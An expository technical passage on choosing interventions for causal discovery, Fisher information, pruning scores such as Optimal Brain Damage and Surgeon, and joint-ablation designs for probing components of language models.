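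Their greedy method, OptSingle, starts from the set of graphs that are still tied. For each variable, it finds the largest number of arrows that an intervention on that variable could leave without a direction. It then picks the variable for which this number is smallest. In the three-variable example, an intervention on X₂ settles the direction of both arrows whatever the true graph is. An intervention on X₁ settles both if X₁ points at X₂, because X₃ pointing at X₂ as well would create a collider, which would have been detectable in passive data. If X₂ points at X₁, the direction of the other arrow remains unknown. The worst case is zero undirected arrows for X₂ and one for X₁, so the method picks X₂.

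They also studied interventions on several variables at once. If the largest group of variables that are all joined to one another by undirected edges has ω members, then log₂ ω such interventions, rounded up, are always enough to orient every edge, and in the worst case that many are needed. For a group of eight, that is three interventions. This reduces the number of experiments, though each one may set many variables.

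Hauser and Bühlmann tested these methods on 4,000 random Gaussian networks with 10 to 40 variables. With unlimited data, OptSingle clearly beat choosing variables purely at random. A much simpler rule, choosing at random among the variables that still have an undirected edge, achieved most of the same improvement. Choosing the variable with the most undirected edges did as well as OptSingle.

The advantage shrank further with limited data. At 50 samples per intervention, random choice did as well as the optimal methods. At 500, the optimal methods did not differ significantly from the simpler random rule, and their advantage over random choice became noticeable only at 5,000. OptSingle assumes that the current set of tied graphs is correct and that one intervention on a variable permanently determines the direction of all its arrows. Neither assumption holds with few samples, and estimation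 errors then matter more than the choice of target.

### Expected information gain over graphs

A Bayesian experimenter can account for sampling error by giving every graph a probability and choosing the intervention expected to most reduce uncertainty about which graph is correct. Cho, Berger and Peng (2016) take this approach in *Reconstructing Causal Biological Networks through Active Learning*. They use the same expected information gain as the linear Gaussian formula, but with the graph as the unknown.

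Suppose the experimenter has enough passive data on X and Y to know the weights and noise variances for each direction, and considers both directions equally likely. Determining the direction then takes one bit of information. Another passive sample provides no information about it, while numerical integration gives an expected 0.04 bits for do(X = 0) and 0.38 bits for do(X = 2). Setting X to 2 is more informative because the two networks then predict different means for Y as well as different variances, whereas with X at its mean of 0 they differ only in the variance.

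The gain can't be calculated exactly for a larger network, because it is an average over all graphs and all possible outcomes. Cho and colleagues estimate it by drawing 1,000 graphs from the current distribution and simulating 100 outcomes for each candidate intervention. An intervention scores highly when each sampled graph predicts a narrow range of outcomes but the ranges differ between graphs. They recommend the method only for networks of fewer than about 30 variables, because the number of possible graphs grows so fast with the number of variables.

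The first test used a simulated Gaussian network of ten variables. Starting from ten passive samples, the method chose single knock-outs one at a time. After seven knock-outs, its distribution over graphs was close to the one from the full data set. Random choice needed almost twice as many knock-outs to get that close.

A harder test used DREAM4, a public benchmark of five simulated ten-gene networks with realistic noise and feedback loops. The learners started with 11 samples without targeted interventions. They could then choose from 20 interventions per network, a knock-out and a knock-down (a partial reduction in activity) for each gene. Both the informed and the random learner eventually used all 20, so the comparison measures how quickly they learned.

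On the two networks with the fewest and longest loops, the informed choice recovered the true arrows clearly faster than random choice. On the other three, it did not clearly improve accuracy. It still reached its final distribution over graphs much sooner, but that distribution was less accurate because the method assumes that a graph has no loops. Information gain measures how much the experimenter's beliefs are expected to change under the assumed model, so if that model is wrong, choosing experiments this way may only lead to the wrong answer sooner.

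An intervention may also have a different effect from the one modeled. Cho and colleagues fitted their model to 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, some taken after chemical perturbations. Including the perturbed cells did not make the recovered network more accurate. The likely reason, according to earlier work they cite, is that the chemicals changed the activity of the target proteins, while the model represented a change in their amount. Ablations carry a similar risk, the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

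In *ABCD-Strategy*, Agrawal, Squires and colleagues (2019) extended the method to batches of experiments and used Fisher information inside each sampled graph. With enough data, the distribution of a graph's weights is approximately Gaussian around the best estimate, and its covariance is the inverse of the total Fisher information. This spread shrinks as data accumulate, leaving the graph as the main source of uncertainty, so they use the best estimate of each graph's weights instead of averaging over possible weights.

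They also proved that if samples are unlimited and all the tied graphs are equally likely, maximizing information gain is the same as minimizing the average logarithm of the number of graphs that remain tied. In the example with two chains and a fork, intervening on X₂ provides log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and intervening on X₁ provides 0.92 bits. Maximizing information gain therefore selects X₂, as counting arrows does. When samples are limited, information gain has the advantage that it can select the same intervention again if the first run was too noisy to distinguish the graphs, whereas a rule that only counts arrows never repeats an intervention.

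### Later methods and random choice

*Interventions, Where and How?* (2022) introduced CBED, which chooses both the variable to intervene on and the value to set it to, and also works when the relationships between variables are nonlinear. On simulated networks of 50 variables, CBED recovered the graph faster than random choice, and searching for the best value worked better than always setting the variable to zero. On simulated gene networks, where a knock-out fixes the value at zero, CBED was significantly better than random choice on some networks, but random choice was competitive on others.

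In *Trust Your ∇*, Olko, Zając and colleagues (2022) proposed GIT, a method whose score takes less computation. GIT requires a learning algorithm that stores a probability for each possible arrow and improves these probabilities by gradient descent. For each candidate intervention, GIT simulates data from the current model and measures how large a gradient those data would produce. It then performs the intervention with the largest average gradient. This resembles a Fisher calculation, because when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the data come from the model itself, the average squared length of the gradient equals the trace of the Fisher information matrix. The correspondence is only approximate because the loss in GIT averages over graphs in a different way.

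Olko and colleagues compared GIT with CBED, random choice and AIT, an older method that picks the interventions whose predicted outcomes vary most across the sampled graphs, relative to the noise. They ran the methods on twelve graphs with budgets of 1,056 and 3,200 interventional samples, for a total of 24 comparisons. The table shows how often each method was best or statistically tied for best.

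| Method | Average error during learning | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GIT | 18 | 17 |
| Random | 12 | 22 |
| AIT | 6 | 10 |
| CBED | 6 | 7 |

GIT learned faster, especially with the smaller budget, where its average error was the lowest or tied for lowest on 11 of the 12 graphs. But by the end, random choice was among the best methods more often than GIT. The random rule intervenes on every variable once before repeating any, so with enough rounds it collects nearly everything a targeted method would.

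Another of their experiments, with 25 variables, 25 rounds and 1,024 samples per round, isolates the effect of intervention order. On five of the six graphs, both GIT and random choice intervened on every variable exactly once, so only the order could differ. On a graph where many variables point at one, GIT's average error was 5.0 arrows, against 9.9 for random choice. On a graph with an arrow between every pair, the order hardly mattered, with average errors of 100.9 and 101.1.

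These results are for categorical variables, but activations in a neural network are closer to continuous ones. In graphs of 50 continuous variables, Olko and colleagues found that GIT did no better than choosing both the variable and its value at random. CBED and AIT seemed to do slightly better than random on one of two types of graph and no better on the other.

### FOCUS: a lower bound on the number of runs

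All these methods use a fixed budget. FOCUS, by Haijie Xu and Chen Zhang, also determines when to stop. It starts with no data and assumes a linear Gaussian model. The experimenter specifies an accuracy ε and an error probability δ, and the algorithm should, with probability at least 1 − δ, return the right graph and estimate every weight to within ε.

Its design is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models, which is the average log ratio of the probabilities they assign to an outcome when the first model is true. It measures how much evidence against the second model each run adds on average.

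Call the true model θ. A rival λ is any model with a different graph, or with some weight that differs by at least r. Let αₐ be the share of runs that goes to action a, where an action is either a passive sample or an intervention on one variable. The information rate of the best design is

C_r(θ) = max over α of min over λ of Σₐ αₐ KL(Pₐ^θ ‖ Pₐ^λ)

This has the form of a game. The experimenter chooses the shares of the actions, an opponent responds with the rival that those actions distinguish least well, and the experimenter tries to make even this rival easy to exclude. *FOCUS* proves that any algorithm with the required reliability must satisfy

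average number of runs ≥ (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ) / C_r(θ), with r = 2ε

The algorithm only needs to separate models whose weights are at least 2ε apart, because a single estimate can be within ε of both models if they are closer than that.

As an example of the bound, suppose X acts on Y with weight 1, interventions can set either variable to any value from −2 to 2, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05, and the limits on the noise variances are loose. The best design always sets X to 2 or −2. The hardest rival to exclude has the right graph, a weight of 0.8 or 1.2, and a noise variance of 1.16, which makes the difference in weight harder to detect. Its divergence is ½ log 1.16, or 0.074 per run. The numerator of the bound is 2.65, so the experimenter needs at least about 36 runs on average. Rivals with the wrong graph are far easier to exclude. Their divergence is at least ½ log 5, or 0.80 per run, so the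 bound for finding the graph alone is only 3.3 runs.

### How the divergence relates to Fisher information

For two models with the same graph and nearly the same parameters, the divergence is approximately a Fisher calculation. Let h be the vector of differences between their parameters, and Fₐ the Fisher information matrix for one run of action a. Then

KL(Pₐ^θ ‖ Pₐ^(θ+h)) ≈ ½ hᵀFₐh

The divergence is zero when h is zero and is never negative, so its expansion there has no linear term. The coefficients of the quadratic term are the average products of the scores, which are the entries of Fₐ. In the example with X and Y, setting X to 2 gives an information of 4 about the weight, so for a difference of 0.2 the approximate divergence is ½ × 0.04 × 4 = 0.08. The exact value was 0.074, slightly lower because the rival also has a different noise variance.

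Near the truth, the max-min game resembles the Fisher criterion that minimizes the largest variance of any single weight. Let F be the average of the matrices Fₐ, weighted by the shares αₐ. Among rivals whose j-th weight differs by r, the smallest value of ½ hᵀFh is r² divided by twice the j-th diagonal entry of F⁻¹. The opponent picks the weight for which that entry is largest, so the best design makes the largest entry as small as possible. D-optimality and A-optimality instead combine all the variances, so under them several good estimates can make up for a poor one.

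But the game also includes rivals that are far from the truth, and this can change the design. In the three-variable gene network, interventions set X₁ to 1 or −1 and X₂ to 3 or −3. If every run sets X₁, the weight from X₁ to X₂ has the largest variance, 1.21 divided by the number of runs. Every other action gives less information about that weight, so a worst-case Fisher design would set X₁ in every run. A D-optimal design would set X₂ in about a quarter of them.

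Setting X₁ in every run would leave the graph undetermined, because a rival in which X₃ acts on X₂ could reproduce the data exactly. That rival's divergence would be zero, and so would C_r(θ) for the design. The best design in the max-min game must therefore include some runs that set X₂ or X₃, although the Fisher matrix gives no reason to include them. With r = 0.2, about one run in a hundred on X₂ is enough, because each such run provides more than a hundred times as much evidence against the reversed arrow as a run on X₁ provides about the hardest weight.

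### Why the two extreme values are enough

An intervention can use any value in its range, so there are infinitely many possible actions. Xu and Zhang reduce them to two per variable, the ends of the range. Because only the average outcomes change with the chosen value u, and in proportion to it, the divergence between any two models has the form

KL = c + d u², with d ≥ 0

For the two networks with X and Y, for example, the information is 0.097 + u²/4. This curve is convex, so its value at an interior point is never above the corresponding weighted average of its values at the two ends. Moving any share of the runs at u = 1 to the ends of the range, three quarters to 2 and one quarter to −2, therefore doesn't reduce the information. The same split doesn't reduce the information against any other rival, so it cannot reduce the minimum over rivals either.

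With p variables, this leaves 2p + 1 actions, two interventions on each variable plus the passive sample. When the range is symmetric around zero, as in the paper's experiments, the two ends are equally informative because the divergence depends only on u². The result depends on linearity, so it would not hold for the tanh unit.

### The algorithm step by step

The experimenter doesn't know θ, so FOCUS replaces it with the current estimate and learns the shares of the actions as data arrive. Each round has five steps:

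1. Choose an action and observe one sample. If the algorithm has used some action fewer than √t times after t rounds, it repeats the least-used one. Otherwise it takes the action whose actual count is lowest relative to the total of its shares so far.
2. Find the graph, weights and noise variances that make all the data so far most probable.
3. Check whether the evidence is sufficient to stop.
4. Find the rival of the current estimate that is hardest to distinguish under the current shares. Here a rival's weight must differ by at least ε.
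5. Calculate the divergence rₐ between the estimate and this rival for each action. Multiply each share αₐ by exp(η rₐ), then rescale the shares so that they sum to one. The algorithm adjusts the learning rate η automatically.

Without the forced repetitions in step 1, an early wrong estimate could lead the algorithm to abandon the intervention that would correct it. These repetitions take up a shrinking fraction of the runs, since √t grows more slowly than t.

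The shares in step 5 are fractions, but each round allows only one action, so the algorithm compares counts with accumulated shares to make the actual proportions follow the intended ones over time. It also never has to solve the whole max-min problem at once, because repeated small adjustments to the shares approach the solution.

For the stopping rule, let Nₜ(a) be the number of times the algorithm has used action a. The accumulated evidence is

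dₜ = min over rivals λ of Σₐ Nₜ(a) KL(Pₐ^estimate ‖ Pₐ^λ)

If the current estimate is wrong, the true model is one of its rivals, so the divergence between the estimate and the truth must be at least dₜ. Xu and Zhang derive an upper limit fₜ(dₜ) on the probability of such a large divergence. The algorithm stops when

(π²t²/6) fₜ(dₜ) < δ

The factor in front is needed because the algorithm checks after every sample and so has many chances to stop too early. It limits the probability of a wrong stop at round t to 6δ/(π²t²), and these limits sum to δ over all rounds.

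### How useful the guarantee is

*FOCUS* proves that the average number of runs grows in proportion to log(1/δ), as in the lower bound, so making δ ten times smaller adds a roughly fixed number of runs. The theorem gives no usable estimate of how many runs an experiment will take. The limit fₜ(dₜ) falls roughly as exp(−κdₜ), and κ comes from a formula that allows for the worst network within the assumed limits. With the settings of the paper's own six-variable experiments, the formula gives a κ below 4 × 10⁻¹³, and the rule as written would need trillions of runs before it could stop. The experiments did stop, so they cannot have used this constant.

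The way FOCUS distributes its runs does not depend on κ, and the experiments support this allocation. They covered five combinations of network size and density, with five, six or seven variables and 1,000 random networks per combination. Interventions set a variable to 2 or −2, and the target accuracy was 0.07. The experiments compared FOCUS with CBED, AIT and a random version of FOCUS that used the same estimator and actions but gave each action an equal share of the runs.

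FOCUS improved slightly more slowly than the other three methods in the first rounds, then overtook them on both the number of wrong arrows and the largest error in any weight. This happened in all five combinations. The comparison with the random version is the most informative because the two differ only in how they choose interventions. CBED and AIT are designed to recover the graph, so they were at a disadvantage on the weights. The graph was often correct well before the weights settled, consistent with the gap between 3.3 and 36 runs in the two-variable example.

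The networks were small because the exact algorithm requires a lot of computation. In every round it goes through all orderings of the variables, all possible sets of parents and all combinations of positive and negative weights. Seven variables have 5,040 orderings. Approximate searches could handle larger graphs, but the guarantees would no longer automatically apply.

A neural network's architecture fixes the direction of every arrow, since information within a forward pass flows only from earlier layers to later ones. This removes the search over orderings, but the number of possible graphs is still enormous. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in different layers, and each pair may have an arrow that matters for a given behaviour.

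## Network pruning: Fisher information as a forecast of what a deletion does

A researcher can read every weight in a trained neural network, and the same input always produces the same output probabilities. The researcher can therefore run an input twice, once with the network intact and once with a component ablated, while keeping everything else identical. Biologists who knock out genes, by contrast, have to infer how the genes interact from noisy measurements.

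### Paired runs

The three-variable gene network shows how much this helps. The total effect of X₁ on X₃ is 0.5, made up of 0.9 directly and −0.4 through X₂. If X₁ is 0.3 in one sample, and we replay that sample with the same noise values but force X₁ to its mean of 0, X₃ loses 0.27 through the direct arrow and gains 0.12 through X₂, so it falls by 0.15. Dividing this by 0.3 gives exactly the total effect, 0.5.

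The noise is the same in both runs, so it cancels. A single pair of runs, one with X₁ held at its mean, is therefore enough to find X₁'s total effect on X₃, unless X₁ was already at its mean and the ablation changed nothing. When every run had fresh noise, the same ablation gave no information about that effect.

Pearl classes such comparisons as counterfactual. Eslami (2026) writes in *Interventional Score Geometry for Causal Inference* that they require a link, such as shared noise, between the actual and hypothetical outcomes of a single unit. Researchers have to assume this link for a patient or a cell, but they can get it for a neural network by running the network again.

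The effect of ablating a component, such as an attention head, varies from prompt to prompt, whereas the effect per unit of X₁ in the linear model is the same in every sample. One pair of runs therefore doesn't show whether the component matters on other inputs. The quantity to estimate is the average effect over prompts, and the noise is the variation around that average.

Pairing keeps this noise small. Suppose the output score has a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, with or without the ablation, while the ablation's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 runs, a researcher could test 50 prompts both ways and estimate the average effect with a variance of 0.25/50, or 0.005. Using 100 different prompts, half of them with the ablation, would give a variance of 9/50 + 9/50, or 0.36, which is 72 times as large.

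### Fisher information about an activation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so even a network without internal noise defines a probability distribution. Fisher information requires only such a distribution, and the parameter can be the activation instead of an unknown weight.

In a graph with a single arrow from X to Y, an experimenter sets X to u and observes Y = βu + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². The information about the weight β is u²/σ², as in the regression example. Differentiating the log density with respect to u instead gives β²/σ², the information in Y about the value of the intervention. It measures how strongly the distribution of Y responds when u changes. Eslami builds a measure of causal influence from this kind of information. In Eslami's two-variable example, with a weight of 0.8 and a noise variance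 of 1, the information about u is 0.64 for every value of u.

For a network, let h be an activation and z the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities:

pₐ = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The derivative of log pₐ with respect to z_b is 1 − p_b if b is the same token as a, and −p_b otherwise. Averaging the products of these derivatives over tokens drawn from p gives the Fisher information matrix for the logits, diag(p) − ppᵀ. Its diagonal entries are p_b(1 − p_b), and its off-diagonal entries are −p_b p_c. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of h. By the chain rule, the information about the activation is

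F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

If an intervention changes the activation by a small amount d, the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is approximately

KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd

This is the same approximation as for two causal models with nearly equal weights. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that the network's second derivatives do not contribute to it, because they are multiplied by the gradient of the divergence, which is zero at d = 0. F is therefore the exact second derivative of the divergence at d = 0, even though computing it takes only first derivatives of the network.

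With just two possible answers, the forecast becomes

KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p)(g·d)²

where g is the gradient of the logit difference. The product g·d is the attribution-patching estimate of how far the logit difference will move. The Fisher forecast squares that estimate, which removes its sign, and gives it more weight when the model is undecided.

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and an ablation moves the logit difference by 2. The forecast is ½ × 0.09 × 4 = 0.18 nats whether the logit difference rises or falls (a nat is 1.44 bits). The actual divergence is 0.29 nats if it falls, which lowers the probability to 0.55, and 0.11 nats if it rises. For the same shift, the forecast would be 0.5 nats if the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.5, and 0.002 nats if it gave 0.999. Ranking ablations by how much they change the logit difference can therefore give a very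 different order from ranking them by divergence.

### Tests on small changes

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared this forecast with measured divergences for 99 small changes to activations in 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. This confirms the formula for small steps, but an ablation moves an activation all the way to its replacement value, which may not be a small step.

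In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) tried random changes of several sizes in models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. The formula predicted the divergence well for moderate changes, which affected the output enough to measure reliably. It predicted cross-entropy, the model's loss on the actual next token, much less accurately. For that loss, the gradient alone did about as well as the gradient and the Fisher term together.

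The difference arises because the divergence compares the new output with the model's own earlier prediction, so it is at its minimum before the deletion. The cross-entropy usually has a nonzero gradient at that point, since the model rarely predicts the next token with certainty. Fisher information therefore forecasts how much the output will change, but a researcher also needs the gradient to forecast whether it will get better or worse.

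F can also help to choose between interventions. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses F to change one property of the output, such as the tense of a verb, while disturbing unrelated predictions as little as possible. For the same change in the target property, a version that ignored F and weighted all directions in activation space equally disturbed unrelated predictions more, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B.

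### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Most of the evidence about larger changes comes from pruning. Engineers prune a network by permanently deleting weights or components to reduce the resources it needs to run, so they have long needed to predict how much damage a deletion will do.

LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced Optimal Brain Damage in 1989. For a change d in the weights, the change in the training loss is approximately

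ΔL ≈ gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient of the loss and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. As *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) explains, the method assumes that training has converged, so g is zero, and that weights do not interact, so only the diagonal of H matters. Deleting the weight wₖ sets dₖ = −wₖ, which gives the score ½ Hₖₖ wₖ².

A few years later, Hassibi and Stork argued that ignoring the off-diagonal entries was too strong an assumption, according to *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian and the score

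wₖ² / (2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ)

*Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) notes that Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates the damage after the remaining weights have adjusted to compensate. For example, if the loss is quadratic and two weights are both 1 with nearly duplicate inputs, the Hessian H might have 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Optimal Brain Damage forecasts that deleting either weight will increase the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon raises the other weight to 1.9 and forecasts an increase of only 0.095. Both forecasts are right, but they describe different interventions. An ablation leaves the other weight unchanged, so it increases the loss by 0.5, as Optimal Brain Damage forecasts.

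The Optimal Brain Surgeon score has a direct connection to experimental design. If H is the Fisher information matrix for the weights, [H⁻¹]ₖₖ is the Cramér–Rao bound on the variance of an estimate of wₖ, and the score is half the squared ratio of the weight to its smallest possible standard error. Pruning by this score removes the weight that is hardest to distinguish from zero using the data.

The full Hessian is hard to store for a network with millions or billions of weights, and it may not have an inverse, as *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes. One solution is to prune one layer at a time, trying to preserve that layer's output. The Hessian then depends only on the layer's inputs, and each row of the weight matrix can be pruned separately. *OBS-Diff* (2025) describes a method called SparseGPT that removes weights in a fixed order, which further reduces the computation needed to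 update the inverse after each deletion.

### Fisher pruning

Another solution is to replace the Hessian with Fisher information, which needs only squared gradients. In 2018, Theis and colleagues used the score ½ Fₖₖ θₖ², where θₖ is the weight and Fₖₖ is its Fisher information. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) approximated the Fisher information with almost no extra computation by reusing the running total of squared gradients that many training algorithms already keep. Pruning an image classifier with this approximation worked slightly less well than with the usual Fisher score but much better than random deletion.

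Random deletion is an easy baseline to beat. In *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a harder one, deleting the smallest weights first. They trained two small networks on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), and pruned from 0 to 100 percent of the weights without retraining. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained, averaged over all pruning levels and five repetitions.

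| Network and data | Weight size | Fisher information | Both, computed once | Both, recomputed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.891 | 0.924 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.633 | 0.634 | 0.890 | 0.893 |
| Vision transformer, MNIST | 0.764 | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.865 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.678 | 0.484 | 0.751 | 0.791 |

Fisher information alone did worse than weight size in three of the four tests and no better in the fourth. It measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a weight, but deletion changes the weight by its full size. The combined score, √Fₖₖ |θₖ|, accounts for both sensitivity and size, and ranks weights in the same order as ½ Fₖₖ θₖ². An ablation score likewise needs to include both the output's sensitivity to an activation and the distance from the activation's current value to its replacement.

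Recomputing the score as the network shrank helped in every test, especially on the vision transformers. A version that also tracked how F changes as each weight moves to zero took up to 10,720 times as long, yet did no better than the recomputed score in three of the four tests. In these small networks, then, the main problem with the one-time forecast was that earlier deletions had made it out of date.

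Many pruning scores use the empirical Fisher information, which computes gradients using the labels in the data instead of averaging over the model's own predictions. Berman and colleagues warn that the two versions agree at a perfectly fitted optimum but not in general. The F in the divergence formula is the version that averages over the model's predictions.

### Deleting whole components of language models

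Researchers have extended these scores from single weights to attention heads and larger parts. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) describes Michel and colleagues' (2019) widely used score, a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if a head were masked. According to *BOSCH* (2026), Kwon and colleagues (2022) rank heads and feed-forward blocks using empirical Fisher information.

*Less is MoE* (2026) applied such a score to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Of the scores the researchers compared, the Fisher score gave the best results on every task when they removed half of the model.

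A Fisher score can be only slightly better than other informed scores for choosing what to prune. Mudarisov and colleagues pruned the updates that layers make to individual token positions. Their Fisher score did far better than random choice, but only modestly better than attention weights, gradient-based scores, or a sensitivity measure without the Fisher weighting.

A researcher can also measure the damage directly. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks one head at a time and records the average rise in cross-entropy. This is feasible for hundreds of heads, so for single ablations a forecast mainly saves time. A forecast becomes necessary for sets of components, because there are too many sets to test.

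#### Predicting joint damage from single ablations

Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CoCurve*, combined measurement and forecasting in this way. They divided Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into 768 units, each a group of attention heads or of feed-forward neurons, and ablated each unit once. For each ablation they recorded how the logits changed. If the changes from separate ablations simply add up, the divergence from removing a set S is approximately

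KL ≈ ½ Σᵤ Hᵤᵤ + Σᵤ<ᵥ Hᵤᵥ, summed over the units in S

Each Hᵤᵥ is the average of δᵤᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δᵥ over text positions, where δᵤ is the measured change in the logits from ablating unit u. These measured changes replace the Jacobian. The 768 single ablations give an estimate for each of the 294,528 pairs.

Suppose again that the right answer has a probability of 0.9, and that ablating either of two heads lowers the logit difference by 1. The forecast is 0.045 nats for each head and 0.18 for both, twice the sum of the separate forecasts. If the heads push in opposite directions, the joint forecast is zero. This interaction comes entirely from the divergence formula, since the logit changes add exactly. The method can't detect a head that becomes active only after another is removed, because no single ablation would show its effect.

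Gong and colleagues compared the forecast with the measured divergence for 26 sets with the same parameter budget. Ten of these were small variations on the set they chose. Even among these similar sets, the forecast ranking correlated positively with the measured one, so the forecast did more than separate sensible sets from random ones.

The researchers used both the forecast and direct measurements to choose what to delete. They varied the strength of the interaction terms from zero to full, generated a candidate set for each distinct result, and chose the set with the lowest measured divergence on separate text. In a check on ten models, full strength was never the best choice, but including interactions still improved the selection. When the researchers pruned 30 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model with a fixed split between attention and feed-forward units, including interactions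 lowered the divergence on test text by 0.24 nats.

A further experiment tested units with low individual scores but strong predicted interactions. The researchers removed a set of these units from each of five models and, for comparison, a set of weakly interacting units of the same type, size and individual score. Removing the strongly interacting units did more damage in 19 of 20 groups of tasks, by up to 23.7 percentage points. A ranking based on single deletions would have rated the two sets about equally safe to remove.

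Pruning scores commonly ignore interactions between components. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) notes that existing methods for removing experts score each one independently. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) notes that first-order rankings of weights can likewise miss weights that matter only jointly.

### Which deletion teaches the most

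Pruning scores predict which deletion will change the output most or least. In experimental design, the researcher wants the deletion that will teach them most, which can be quite a different one. In the model Y = βu + ε, the response to the intervention u depends on β²/σ², while the information about the weight β depends on u²/σ². If β is zero, changing u has no effect on Y, but a run at a large u is still very informative because it shows that β is close to zero.

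The expected information gain from one measurement is ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits, where v is the researcher's uncertainty about the noise-free result, expressed as a variance, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. It doesn't depend on the size of the predicted effect.

Suppose earlier work suggests that ablating head A will lower the logit difference by 5, give or take 0.1. The best guess for head B is no effect, give or take 1. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, ablating A provides 0.03 bits of information and ablating B provides 1.16. An engineer who wants a smaller model should keep A and would be tempted to delete B, but a researcher who wants to understand the model should test B first.

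Small effects can be just as predictable as large ones. Some attention heads direct most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ablating such heads consistently had little effect on accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in three models. After enough of these results, a researcher would learn little from another such ablation.

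*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which ablating a supposedly unimportant head greatly reduced accuracy. The researchers first ablated one head that their analysis had marked as important in a model with 7 billion parameters, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 68.8 to 1.4 percent. For comparison, they ablated three randomly chosen heads from early layers. Two changed accuracy by less than two points, but the third reduced it by 45.4 points.

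The researchers drew no conclusion from so few heads, and had not checked whether the model had lost the ability to reason or only the ability to produce answers in the right format. But given the unexpected result, they could no longer interpret the expected one as cleanly distinguishing the marked head from other heads in early layers.

Large predicted effects can still be informative to measure because they are often uncertain: the error of the quadratic forecast grows roughly with the cube of the change. In the example with a probability of 0.9, the forecast is too low by 0.11 nats when the logit difference falls by 2, about 70 times the error when it falls by 0.5. But a predicted effect of zero can also be uncertain, if the output responds only to large changes or if another component compensates for the loss. Pruning scores don't include a margin of error, so a researcher who wants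 to use them to choose informative ablations has to estimate it separately, for instance by comparing forecasts with a sample of exact measurements.

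## Joint ablations: when removing several components at once tells more

Some components matter only when another one is missing, and a researcher has to remove several at once to find them. Each joint ablation also gives information about many components, and a researcher can analyze a set of joint ablations with ordinary regression. This brings ablation closer to the classical theory of experimental design than any other method does.

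### Ablation as regression

Suppose a researcher ablates a different set of components in each run. Let zᵢⱼ be 1 if component j is on in run i and 0 if it is off. The simplest model of the output score yᵢ is

yᵢ = b + w₁zᵢ₁ + … + wₙzᵢₙ + εᵢ

where b is the score with all n components off and wⱼ is the amount that component j adds. The network has no noise of its own on a fixed input, but if every run uses a new batch of prompts, the scores vary between batches. The term εᵢ stands for that variation, and s² is its variance.

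The information matrix is then F = (1/s²) Σᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ, with fᵢ = (1, zᵢ₁, …, zᵢₙ). Apart from the factor 1/s², its entries are counts, such as the number of runs with component 3 on, or with components 3 and 5 both on. As with the regression slope, the unknowns don't appear in the matrix, so the researcher can compare two designs using only their lists of ablations.

### Weighing several components at once

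With seven components, eight runs are just enough to estimate the seven weights and b. The obvious plan is to run the network once intact and once with each component ablated. Each estimated effect is then the difference between two scores, so its variance is 2s².

A balanced plan uses the same number of runs but removes four components at a time:

| Run | Components off |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 7 |
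| 3 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 5, 7 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 7 | 2, 4, 6, 7 |
| 8 | 3, 5, 6, 7 |

Each component is off in four runs and on in the other four. To estimate the effect of component 1, the researcher subtracts the average score of runs 2 to 5 from the average of the rest. Every other component is off in two runs of each group, so its effect cancels. The variance of this estimate is s²/4 + s²/4, or s²/2, a quarter of what single ablations give. Reaching s²/2 with single ablations takes at least 27 runs, six of the intact network and three for each component.

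Statisticians call this a weighing design, after the problem of finding the weights of several light objects on an inaccurate scale. No other list of eight runs gives a smaller variance for any of the seven effects. The determinant of F is 1,024 times as large as under the single-ablation plan, so removing several components at once is much better by the D-optimality criterion.

The advantage grows with the number of components. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a balanced design with 148 runs would estimate each effect with a variance of 0.027s², 74 times smaller than the variance from single ablations with 145 runs. But nearly every run would ablate about half of the heads. The network may then no longer do the task at all, and a head's effect could be very different from its effect in the intact network.

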